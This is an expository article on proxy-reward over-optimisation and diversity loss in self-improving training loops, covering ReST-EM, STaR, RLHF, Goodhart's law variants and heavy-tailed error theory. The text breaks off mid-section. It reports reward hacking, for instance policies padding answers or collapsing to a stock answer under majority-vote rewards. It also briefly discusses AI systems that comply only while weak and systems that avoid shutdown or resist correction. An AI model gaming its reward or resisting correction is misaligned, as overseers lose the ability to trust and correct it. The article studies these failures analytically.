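# Over-optimisation of proxy rewards in self-improving training loops, and the loss of diversity it brings

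## What a self-improving loop optimises, and two ways it can go wrong

In a self-improving training loop, a machine-learning model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and the model then trains on the highest-rated ones. Developers of large language models use such loops because human-written examples are limited, chiefly in mathematics, programming and dialogue. The loop raises whatever the scorer measures, which is seldom exactly what the designers want. Over many rounds, the score can keep rising while the quality of the outputs falls. Separately, the model can lose the ability to produce more than a few kinds of answer.

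In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a simple loop of this sort, which they called ReST-EM. They had Google's language model PaLM 2 write 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. A program marked each final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The researchers trained the model on the correct solutions, keeping at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The new model then wrote 32 new solutions to each problem, and the cycle repeated. Accuracy on unseen problems rose by about six percentage points.

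The loop has four steps: generate, score, select and retrain. One pass through these steps is a selection round, and selection pressure is how strongly a round favours high-scoring outputs. Keeping up to ten correct answers per problem applies fairly weak pressure. A related method, RAFT, applies more by keeping only the top-scoring answer to each prompt.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, reserve the term self-improvement for loops that run without ongoing human labelling and feed each round's results into the next. They allow outside help, such as a verifier (an automatic check of correctness) or a separate grading model. A loop that collects fresh human ratings every round falls outside their definition, but it goes through the same four steps and can go wrong in the same ways.

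### How common methods fill the four steps

| Method | Generate | Score | Select | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning (STaR, ReST-EM) | One or many worked answers per problem | Match with a known answer, or a test suite | Keep correct answers | Fine-tune the original model on them |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in rounds | Responses to prompts | A reward model that predicts human preferences | Move probability towards high scorers | Update the model, then collect new preferences and refit the reward model |
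| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | Several answers per problem | A verifier | Move probability towards answers that pass | Update continually |
| Self-graded loop | Several answers per problem | The model's own majority vote or confidence | Move probability towards the favoured answer | Update continually |
| Program evolution | New programs, often variants of earlier ones | An automatic evaluator that runs each program | Keep strong programs in an archive | Often no change to the model; the archive seeds the next batch |

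Much of this work builds on STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a six-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale and an answer for each question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated this until accuracy levelled off. This loop stalls on its own because problems the model never solves provide no training data, so they added a second pass in which the model sees the correct answer and writes a rationale leading to it. When Singh and colleagues tried this addition, they got many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, which the scorer accepted because it checked only the answer.

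Reinforcement learning combines selection and retraining in one weighted update. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their filter approximates this update by giving correct outputs a weight of one and wrong outputs a weight of zero. The practical difference is that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps drawing new outputs from the latest version of the model, while Singh and colleagues drew a large batch from a fixed version before training.

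RLHF needs a reward model, R, to score responses. People compare pairs of responses, and R learns to predict their choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer response y₀ to y₁ as 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀))). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe an iterated version in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Each round takes new pairs of responses from the latest language model, collects preferences on them, trains a new reward model and optimises against it. The process is repeated because optimisation moves the language model's responses away from the text the old reward model was trained on, so the old reward model's scores become extrapolations.

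Program evolution looks least like training but has the same basic structure. Chen, Wang and Qu's (2026) survey of 1,250 papers, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, describes FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which found faster code for Google's own AI infrastructure. In both, a language model proposes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the idea to an agent's own code and keeps an archive of modified versions, each tested on coding benchmarks. In such a system, the archive is what loses diversity, even if the model's weights never change.

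### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the proxy reward

The best-known warning about scores comes from monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reviewed the unhappy experience that followed the British monetary authorities' adoption of a new approach in 1971. His name became attached to the remark that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by authorities who want to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia had already included the paper in the volumes of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The American psychologist Donald Campbell developed a similar law from evaluating social programmes, in versions that go back to 1969. He argued that the more heavily a society relies on a numerical indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more the indicator will damage the process it should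 track. In one of his examples, a school experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being informative once it is used as a target. Campbell's law adds the stronger claim that what it measures also gets worse, and this claim is the one that matters for training loops. Campbell had in mind people acting deliberately, but a loop can cause the same harm without intent because selection favours whatever scores well, for whatever reason. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) identify at least four separate mechanisms that go by the name Goodhart's law.

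In a training loop, the true objective is what the designers want from the system, and the proxy reward is the measurable score that the loop optimises in its place. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\*(x, y) for the true objective, where x is a prompt and y an output, and r̃(x, y) for the proxy. Misspecification occurs whenever r̃ does not preserve r\*'s ranking of outputs. They also define a "proxy gap", r\* − r̃, but the ranking is a safer guide because adding ten to every proxy reward changes the gap for every output without changing which outputs are selected.

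Designers settle for a proxy because human judgement is expensive, noisy and hard to observe, but any proxy discards information. In Wang and colleagues' example, a flawed scorer may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Training on that mark alone would not favour the proof.

### Measuring how far a model has moved, and how much range it has left

Researchers treat the model in such a loop as a policy, a probability distribution over outputs: for a prompt x, it gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x). The reference model, π_ref, is the model as it stood before optimisation. The usual measure of how far the policy has moved from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

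D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference model solves a problem a quarter of the time, and a round of filtering and retraining removes every wrong answer without changing the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Each correct answer is now four times as probable, so the policy has moved log 4, or about 1.39 nats, from the reference model.

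RLHF usually penalises this movement by maximising the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty per nat. The penalty keeps the policy near text that resembles some of the reward model's training data, but it does not correct the reward model itself.

Entropy, −Σ_y π(y | x) · log π(y | x), measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over solutions. A policy that divides its probability equally among eight solutions has an entropy of log 8, about 2.08 nats, and one that always gives the same solution has an entropy of zero. A policy can change a lot while its entropy stays the same. If the probability moves from those eight solutions to eight that used to be very rare, still divided equally, the KL divergence is large but the entropy is still 2.08 nats.

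Best-of-n means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. It doesn't change any weights by itself and is often used only to improve answers at inference time, but a self-improving loop can also use it as its selection step. With n = 32, the chance that the selected output is in the top 5% of the policy's outputs by score is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%.

Much the same arithmetic gives pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

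pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark result averages this over problems. Take one model that solves every problem on 30% of its attempts, and another that solves 40% of the problems every time and the rest never. At k = 1 the second model leads, 40% to 30%. At k = 10 the first reaches 97% and the second is still at 40%. A loop that turns the first model into the second has raised the usual accuracy figure and cut the range of problems that the model can solve at all. This is why researchers use pass@k at large k as a sign of range, though they dispute how good a sign it is. Singh and colleagues checked it for their mathematics loop and found that pass@k had risen at every k they tried, with the biggest gain typically at k = 1. So loss of range is not automatic, at least over a few rounds.

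### Each failure without the other

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy reward past the point where the true objective begins to fall. Diversity loss is a fall in the number of distinct behaviours that the policy produces with appreciable probability. Papers often report them together, and readers can easily mistake one for evidence of the other. Two invented cases illustrate the difference.

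Suppose a reward model has learned to score confident answers highly, and a loop optimises a policy against it on questions about car repair. After some rounds, the policy gives a dozen different diagnoses of the same rattle, all stated with complete confidence and most of them wrong. The proxy reward has gone up and the true objective has gone down, while entropy has hardly changed.

A self-improving loop can lose diversity even when its scorer is perfect. Suppose a geometry problem has two valid proofs, one by similar triangles and one by coordinates, and the policy uses each half the time. Each selection round keeps ten valid proofs at random. The chance of an exact five–five split is only about a quarter (252 in 1,024), so the next policy will probably favour one proof, and the following round starts from that imbalance. The scorer doesn't correct it, because both proofs are valid. After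 enough rounds, one of them disappears. The policy's score doesn't fall, since everything it writes is still valid, but if it has lost the coordinate proof, it will struggle with a later problem that can only be solved with coordinates.

Real cases can be messier, partly because diversity can refer to wording, method or answers, and a claim about it means little unless it specifies which. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a self-graded loop in which the reward for agreeing with the majority suddenly jumped while accuracy on held-out tests collapsed. The model had come to write essentially random text followed by the same stock answer to almost every question. Its token-level entropy was very high, even though its range of final answers had shrunk to about one.

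Quality can also fall because of overfitting or unstable training, so a fall alone doesn't show that the proxy is at fault. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. In overfitting, the model memorises its training examples, so the same measure improves on old data and worsens on new data. In over-optimisation, the proxy reward rises on new data too, and the problem is what it measures. When Singh and colleagues ran their loop on programming problems, results on the training problems kept improving, but results on unseen ones fell in the second round. They suspected overfitting because they had only 2,342 problems to train on. A loop can also become unstable. Chen and colleagues cite a study of code generation in which single-attempt accuracy climbed and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward did check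 the code.

### Which scorers are hardest to satisfy wrongly

Some scorers are much easier to fool than others. Chen and colleagues rank them in four tiers:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, are sound by construction: a proof that passes is a proof.
2. Execution feedback comes from running code against tests, compilers or benchmarks. It is reliable but incomplete, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
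3. Learned judges include reward models and language models that grade other models' work. They are only as good as their own competence, and the loop optimises against their mistakes.
4. Intrinsic signals are the model's own confidence, its agreement with itself, or the likelihood it assigns to its text. They cost almost nothing and are the easiest to satisfy without being right.

Chen and colleagues observe that the loops with the strongest demonstrated gains tend to use scorers near the top, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Scorers nearer the top apply to fewer tasks. Proof checkers work for only a few, while a model can report confidence about anything. Even a proof checker verifies only the statement it is given, which may not be the one that mattered.

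RLVR does not fit on a single rung, since its verifier may be a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key. An answer key is hard to fool about the final answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning that led there. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves room for guesswork and invented reasoning. The wrong rationales that Singh and colleagues got from STaR's second pass support this argument.

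The bottom tier also has a mathematical weakness. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proposition that training on majority-vote rewards drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. On this account, a model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time ends up certain of the wrong one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that consensus supplies a training signal but no independent guarantee of correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this happening in practice, in a three-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave its final answer as 0.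 Every other attempt in the batch did the same, and all of them earned full reward.

The ranking is about over-optimisation and has little bearing on diversity loss. Even if a flawless proof checker had scored the geometry proofs above, one of them would still have disappeared.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Over-optimisation is hard to detect in ordinary use, because anyone who could measure the true objective would have optimised it directly. Experimenters get round this with a gold reward model, a stronger scorer that they hide from the optimiser and treat as the true objective. They can then plot the proxy and gold scores together and find where they diverge. The gold reward model is still only a model, though, and Lambert cautions that the proxy and the true objective diverge somewhat differently in real systems.

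When a self-graded loop trains on problems with known answers, researchers can measure the true objective directly instead of using a stand-in. They withhold the answers during training, then use them to check how the loop performed without outside feedback. Most of this work uses mathematics and science questions, where answers are clearly right or wrong, so it is weaker evidence about tasks such as writing essays or giving advice. Experiments on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) come closest to isolating diversity loss, because their reward is nearly correct and therefore stays close to the true objective.

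Studies of model collapse, the loss of rare outputs when models train on earlier models' outputs, can remove selection to show the effect of training on model outputs alone. Animal and plant breeding and evolutionary search provide evidence about selection over very many generations, which language models cannot yet provide. Their weakness is that the analogy is imperfect, since a policy does not recombine genes as a herd does.

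Reports from production have the advantage of scale and real users, but they rarely include a control group, and as Chen and colleagues note, outsiders see only what the laboratories choose to publish. Trials of remedies provide, in one respect, the strongest evidence about causes. If a larger sample or a better scorer removes the damage and nothing else has changed, that is good reason to think the small sample or the poor scorer caused it.

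## When selecting on an imperfect score lowers the true objective: the theory

Even when a reward model is an imperfect proxy for quality, the highest-scoring of a hundred answers will usually be better than one picked at random. Theorists of over-optimisation study when tighter selection on the score starts to lower the true objective. They can work out most of the answer by analysing a single act of selection, with no retraining.

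### Four ways for a score to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms by which a score stops tracking the true objective once someone selects on it. In the regressional mechanism, the score equals the true objective plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects favourable noise. For example, a reward model fitted to a limited number of human comparisons makes small errors on every answer, so it has probably overrated the top-scoring answer in a large batch.

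In the extremal variant, selection moves outputs into a region where the old relationship between the score and the true objective no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher without limit, and a policy optimised against it will write far more than is useful. Gao et al. had seen optimised policies do this in other experiments. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, such failures may occur because the scorer learned too simple a rule, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some threshold.

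The causal variant arises when the score and the true objective are correlated but raising the score does not raise the objective. Suppose informative answers tend to be long. Choosing the longer of two answers that the policy has already written will then often pick the more informative one, but training the policy to write longer answers can add words without adding information. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the blog post that first set out the four variants, offers a test for causal failures, which disappear if one only samples outputs with high scores and does not intervene to raise the scores. Best-of-n only selects among samples, so it is safer in this respect than the retraining that follows it.

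The adversarial variant requires another agent that has its own goal and adapts to the score. In training, that agent could be the policy itself. Garrabrant's example is an AI system that does what people want only while it lacks the power to do otherwise. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Manheim, replying to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, granted that this variant was less clear than the others and needed further work. The theorems discussed below do not model the adversarial variant.

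Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest score when regressional failure is the only problem, although its true value will fall short of that score. This advice is sound when the noise is normally distributed. Noise that produces extreme errors more often can make further selection harmful, as the heavy-tailed cases below show. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

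### Selection when errors are well behaved

Let V be the true objective for one output, X the scorer's error, and U = V + X the score. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. They contribute equally to the variation in U, so half of any high score is error:

E[V | U = u] = u/2

We now draw 100 outputs and keep the one with the highest score. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51. (*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that yields 2.50.) The standard deviation of U is √2, so the winning score averages about 3.55, of which 1.77 is true value and 1.77 is error. Selecting on V directly would give 2.51, so the noise removes 29% of the possible gain. With 10,000 draws, the winning score rises to about 5.45 and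 V to 2.72, so V is higher even though the score overstates it by more than before.

Gao and colleagues give a more general formula, in which V rises by a constant, positive fraction of any rise in the score, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). They concluded that this kind of noise could not explain why true quality eventually fell in their experiments.

Best-of-n also moves the policy away from the reference model, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Rank the reference model's possible outputs by score and let q be an output's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The largest of n uniform draws has density n·qⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at position q by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the winning outputs:

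D_KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, for n = 100 and about 8.2 nats for n = 10,000. In the normal example, V therefore rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so each extra nat brings a smaller gain.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers had treated it as exact. It is accurate when the n outputs are almost certain to be different. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. But for a model that chooses between two equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. A pass/fail verifier imposes a similar ceiling, because once the batch contains a correct answer, drawing more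 outputs doesn't improve the result.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result above depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, an extremely high score almost always belongs to an ordinary output with a very large error.

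*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to the KL penalty in RLHF. When the true objective V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true objective without bound. When the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, but score no higher than that model on the true objective.

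To prove the second result, they choose a threshold t far out in the tail and construct a policy that behaves like the reference model except that, with total probability c/t, it produces an output scoring above t. This adds at least about c to the average score. If p is the reference model's own probability of scoring above t, the KL cost is at most

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/p]

With a normal tail, the logarithm grows roughly as t², so its ratio to t rises with t. With an exponential tail, the ratio levels off. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the ratio shrinks towards zero.

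Suppose that p = 1/t³ and c = 5. At t = 1,000, the policy produces an extreme output once in 200 attempts, and its KL divergence from the reference model is less than 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the divergence is less than 0.0002 nats for the same gain in average score. A developer who monitored only reward and KL divergence would see a big improvement from a policy that had hardly changed. But nearly all of its outputs would be ones that the reference model might have written, so the true objective would be about the same as before.

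Kwa and colleagues found the same split when they dropped the KL penalty and kept only outputs that scored above a threshold. Under slightly stronger assumptions, raising the threshold increases V indefinitely if the errors are light-tailed, but eventually returns V to its original average if they are heavy-tailed. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation leaves the outputs no better on average than before, not that it makes them worse.

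The theorem also shows only that such policies exist. Training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary penalised training would increase both the reward and the KL divergence. A bounded reward rules out the failure the theorem describes. Verifiers that mark answers 1 or 0 are bounded, but they can still accept wrong answers. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct and pass, 10% are wrong and pass, and the rest fail. Selecting a passing output then gives a correct one 75% of the time. Once a batch contains a passing output, making the batch larger does not change this figure.

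### The shape of the decline

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the strength of selection affects the true objective. They keep the top fraction α of outputs by score and calculate both the average true objective and its correlation with the score among those outputs. When the true objective is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the average true objective rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter, and further selection has no effect. When the errors instead follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the average true objective rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to the average for unselected outputs. Errors that are independent of the true objective can therefore cause stricter selection to lower it, if their tail is heavy enough.

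While the true objective is falling, its correlation with the score becomes negative. An output of low true value needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and with power-law errors the expected overshoot is proportional to the error needed. The worse outputs that clear the threshold therefore tend to do so by a wider margin, and they receive a disproportionate share of the highest scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from the power-law case: selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true objective before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least about half of the outputs. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit does not apply to all errors. In the normal example above, the correlation is only 0.71, so by the formula any selection could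 be counterproductive, yet keeping the best of 100 raised V by 1.77 standard deviations. A developer therefore cannot judge how much selection is safe from the correlation measured on ordinary outputs without some knowledge of the tails.

Later work sorts the possible outcomes into four regimes. The definitions in the table come from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025).

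| Regime | True objective as selection tightens | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the score stays informative | Power-law true objective, power-law error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although its correlation with the score fades to zero | Normal true objective, normal error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Evenly spread true objective, exponential or power-law error |
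| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where the true objective is lowest |

The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a case strong when the correlation turns negative, so the rise and fall of the true objective under power-law errors counts as strong. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions it is weak, because the true objective ends at its average rather than its minimum.

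### When errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores of real reward models have heavy tails. They tested two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were close to normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were heavy-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found none that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

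This is decent evidence that those two models did not have the kind of tail the theorem requires, but it is not conclusive. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and the tail of the reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Also, if reward models have light-tailed errors, and independent light-tailed errors are harmless, true quality should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did.

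Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors were not independent of quality, in that whatever makes a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. Padding does both when a reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Gao and colleagues likewise attributed most of the decline to extremal failure.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how little dependence between error and quality is needed to limit the gains from selection. Let the true quality V be standard normal. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs are scored accurately. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. As the threshold rises, nearly all the outputs above it are middling ones with large positive errors, because only middling outputs have any error. Kwa and colleagues state that the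 average V of the selected outputs then tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling outputs need a smaller error to pass the threshold, but this still supports their point that the average no longer rises without bound.

Selecting on a score whose error depends on the true objective does not always lower that objective. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed errors that are jointly normal with the true objective V and have covariance c with it. If V and the score U both average zero, the expected true objective at score u is u · (Var(V) + c) / Var(U). The slope is the same at every score, so a score that is useful at the start remains useful. The expected true objective can rise and then fall only if its relationship to the score is nonlinear.

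In their second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger when the true objective is low, and V falls towards zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. The rule that heavier tails are worse comes from models with independent errors, and it can fail when the errors are not independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a worse case. If the tail of the error grows thicker as quality gets worse, the expected true objective can fall without limit, even if the error has the same mean and variance at every level of quality.

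### Features that the score leaves out

A score can also fail without random error, because it omits something the designers value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with L features, all of which people want more of. The proxy depends on only some of the features, and a resource limit prevents all L from rising together.

Their first theorem is that if optimisation settles at some state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy, and score higher. Their second theorem concerns the size of the loss. Suppose that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Then optimisation will push utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough.

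They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, and no feature can fall below zero. The system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, so utility is 16. Shifting resources towards the two proxy features raises the proxy score throughout, but utility rises only until all four features equal 5, where it peaks at 20. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, as revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the other two drop to zero.

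A coding loop that rewards passing tests and running fast, but not readability, has the same problem once the easy gains are gone. This result depends on a trade-off between readability and the rewarded qualities. If readable programs were also the fastest, leaving readability out of the score would do no harm. The result also describes the end point of continued optimisation, and choosing the best of a few outputs from an ordinary model may stop well short of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, people can still gain if they regularly revise the proxy as the allocation of resources changes.

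### The geometry of a wrong turn

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain a similar decline geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider an agent with a finite number of states and actions, and describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies fill a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far it lies in that direction.

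If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction will nearly always raise both at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. After enough turns, it may be moving at more than 90 degrees to the true reward, which then falls while the proxy continues to rise. Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments, which simulated small environments with randomly drawn rewards.

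This picture leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the designers know only that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. While that sum is below 90 degrees, the true reward cannot fall. The rule stops optimisation before the first turn that breaks this condition. With θ at 30 degrees, the policy may follow an edge at 50 degrees to the proxy, but not one at 70. The rule will sometimes stop optimisation when the true reward would have kept rising. It also needs a reliable value for θ, which the designers cannot get from the proxy alone.

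### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups both of these theories with other work on limiting optimisation power to reduce the harm from misspecified objectives. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that such a limit is necessary for general-purpose AI. They start from two claims that few would dispute: training never satisfies its objective exactly, because models, data and computing power are finite, and no written objective captures everything that developers want. The score will always differ somewhat from the true objective.

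Maier and colleagues then apply the results on tails, which show that whether optimisation ends well depends on the tail of the discrepancy. Since nobody can write down the true objective, nobody can know that tail or predict the breaking point. They consider the strong regime a plausible default because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score leaves unconstrained. For increasingly autonomous systems, they expect the failure to become an irreversible loss of control, because avoiding shutdown and resisting correction are useful for almost any goal.

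Being certain that the score differs from the true objective does little to support this argument. In the normal example, every output's score contains an error, yet the true objective keeps rising however strong the selection. The argument depends much more on the claim that the strong regime is the default, which is a judgement rather than a theorem. The results cited for that claim cover particular distributions and mostly assume independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in their measurements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the claim better, since general-purpose systems certainly have omitted features and limited resources.

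Even if nobody can write down the true objective, developers may still be able to find where further selection starts to lower it, because people can judge outputs without having a formula for their judgement. Developers can keep some measure out of the selection process, such as fresh human ratings or reserved tests. Garrabrant notes that a second proxy accurately estimates the true value if its errors are independent of the first proxy's errors. In the normal example, let W = V + Y, where Y is a new, independent standard normal error. The best-of-100 winners have an average score of 3.55, but their average W is 1.77, the same as their average true value. With 400 prompts, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.06. Developers could increase n step by step and stop when average W stopped rising.

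The developers would then find the breaking point by reaching it. Maier and colleagues would still be right that nobody had located it in advance, but that would no longer be enough to justify a fixed limit. If the developers can return to an earlier version of the model, going slightly too far does little harm.

Independence is the hard condition to meet here, because reward models learn from human ratings and fresh raters may share the original raters' blind spots. If half the variance of the scorer's error comes from a blind spot that also affects W, the average W of the winners is 2.66, an overestimate of 0.89. W can then keep rising after V has started to fall. If developers repeatedly choose the version with the best W, this held-out measure also becomes a proxy.

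Averages can also miss rare disasters. A failure that affects one output in 1,000 has a 67% chance of not appearing in a sample of 400. Maier and colleagues' argument for a limit set in advance is strongest for rare failures that are also irreversible, and for systems that can mislead the people measuring them. Both conditions depend on the argument's assumptions about autonomous systems, which some philosophers dispute, and not on the mathematics of tails.

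Even there, developers have to choose the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but they do not say how to set either. Without any knowledge of where the breaking point is, developers could not call any amount of optimisation safe. To set a usable limit, they need some evidence about the true objective, such as Karwowski and colleagues' bound on the angle, and that evidence has to come from the same sort of held-out measurement.

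## Why repeated selection uses up variation: the theory

Selecting outputs once leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can always draw another batch from the same distribution. Retraining removes that option because the next round's outputs come from a model trained on the outputs selected in the last round. Whatever those selected outputs lacked becomes rarer from then on. Over many rounds, a small scoring error can grow into a large one, and the loop can lose good outputs that the scorer never penalised.

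### From one round to many

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop based on image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in public datasets that developers use to train later models. In the analysis, a model draws K outputs from its current distribution p_t, and a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r is the reward. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula used in RLHF.

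An output becomes more or less common among the winners according to how it fares against K − 1 rivals from the same model:

p_winner(x) = p_t(x) · E[ K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(rival))) ]

When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the average of exp(r) over the model's outputs, whichever rivals happen to turn up, and the two Ks cancel. If the next model reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, then

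p_next(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

The denominator is the same for every output and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each round therefore multiplies an output's relative probability by exp(r(x)), and t rounds multiply it by exp(t·r(x)).

KL-regularised training, the RLHF objective with its penalty of β per nat, leads to the same formula. Define a policy π\*(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective can then be rewritten as

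β·log Z − β·D_KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, so the best policy is π\*. With β = 1/t, π\* is exactly the loop's distribution after t rounds. Ten rounds of picking winners and retraining on them are equivalent to KL-regularised training with β = 0.1, and another ten rounds halve β to 0.05. This equivalence holds even if nobody writes down a reward function or chooses a penalty.

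*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a loop with a fixed scorer counts the same evidence again in every round. After 30 rounds, the policy is as concentrated as if 30 independent scorers had given the same rewards, even though they all came from one scorer.

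### Progress depends on the variance that remains

The update also shows how fast the reward can rise. Write w for exp(r). The average of w in the next round is E[w²]/E[w], so the gain over the current average is Var(w)/E[w]. Ferbach and colleagues proved a version of this for any K of at least 2:

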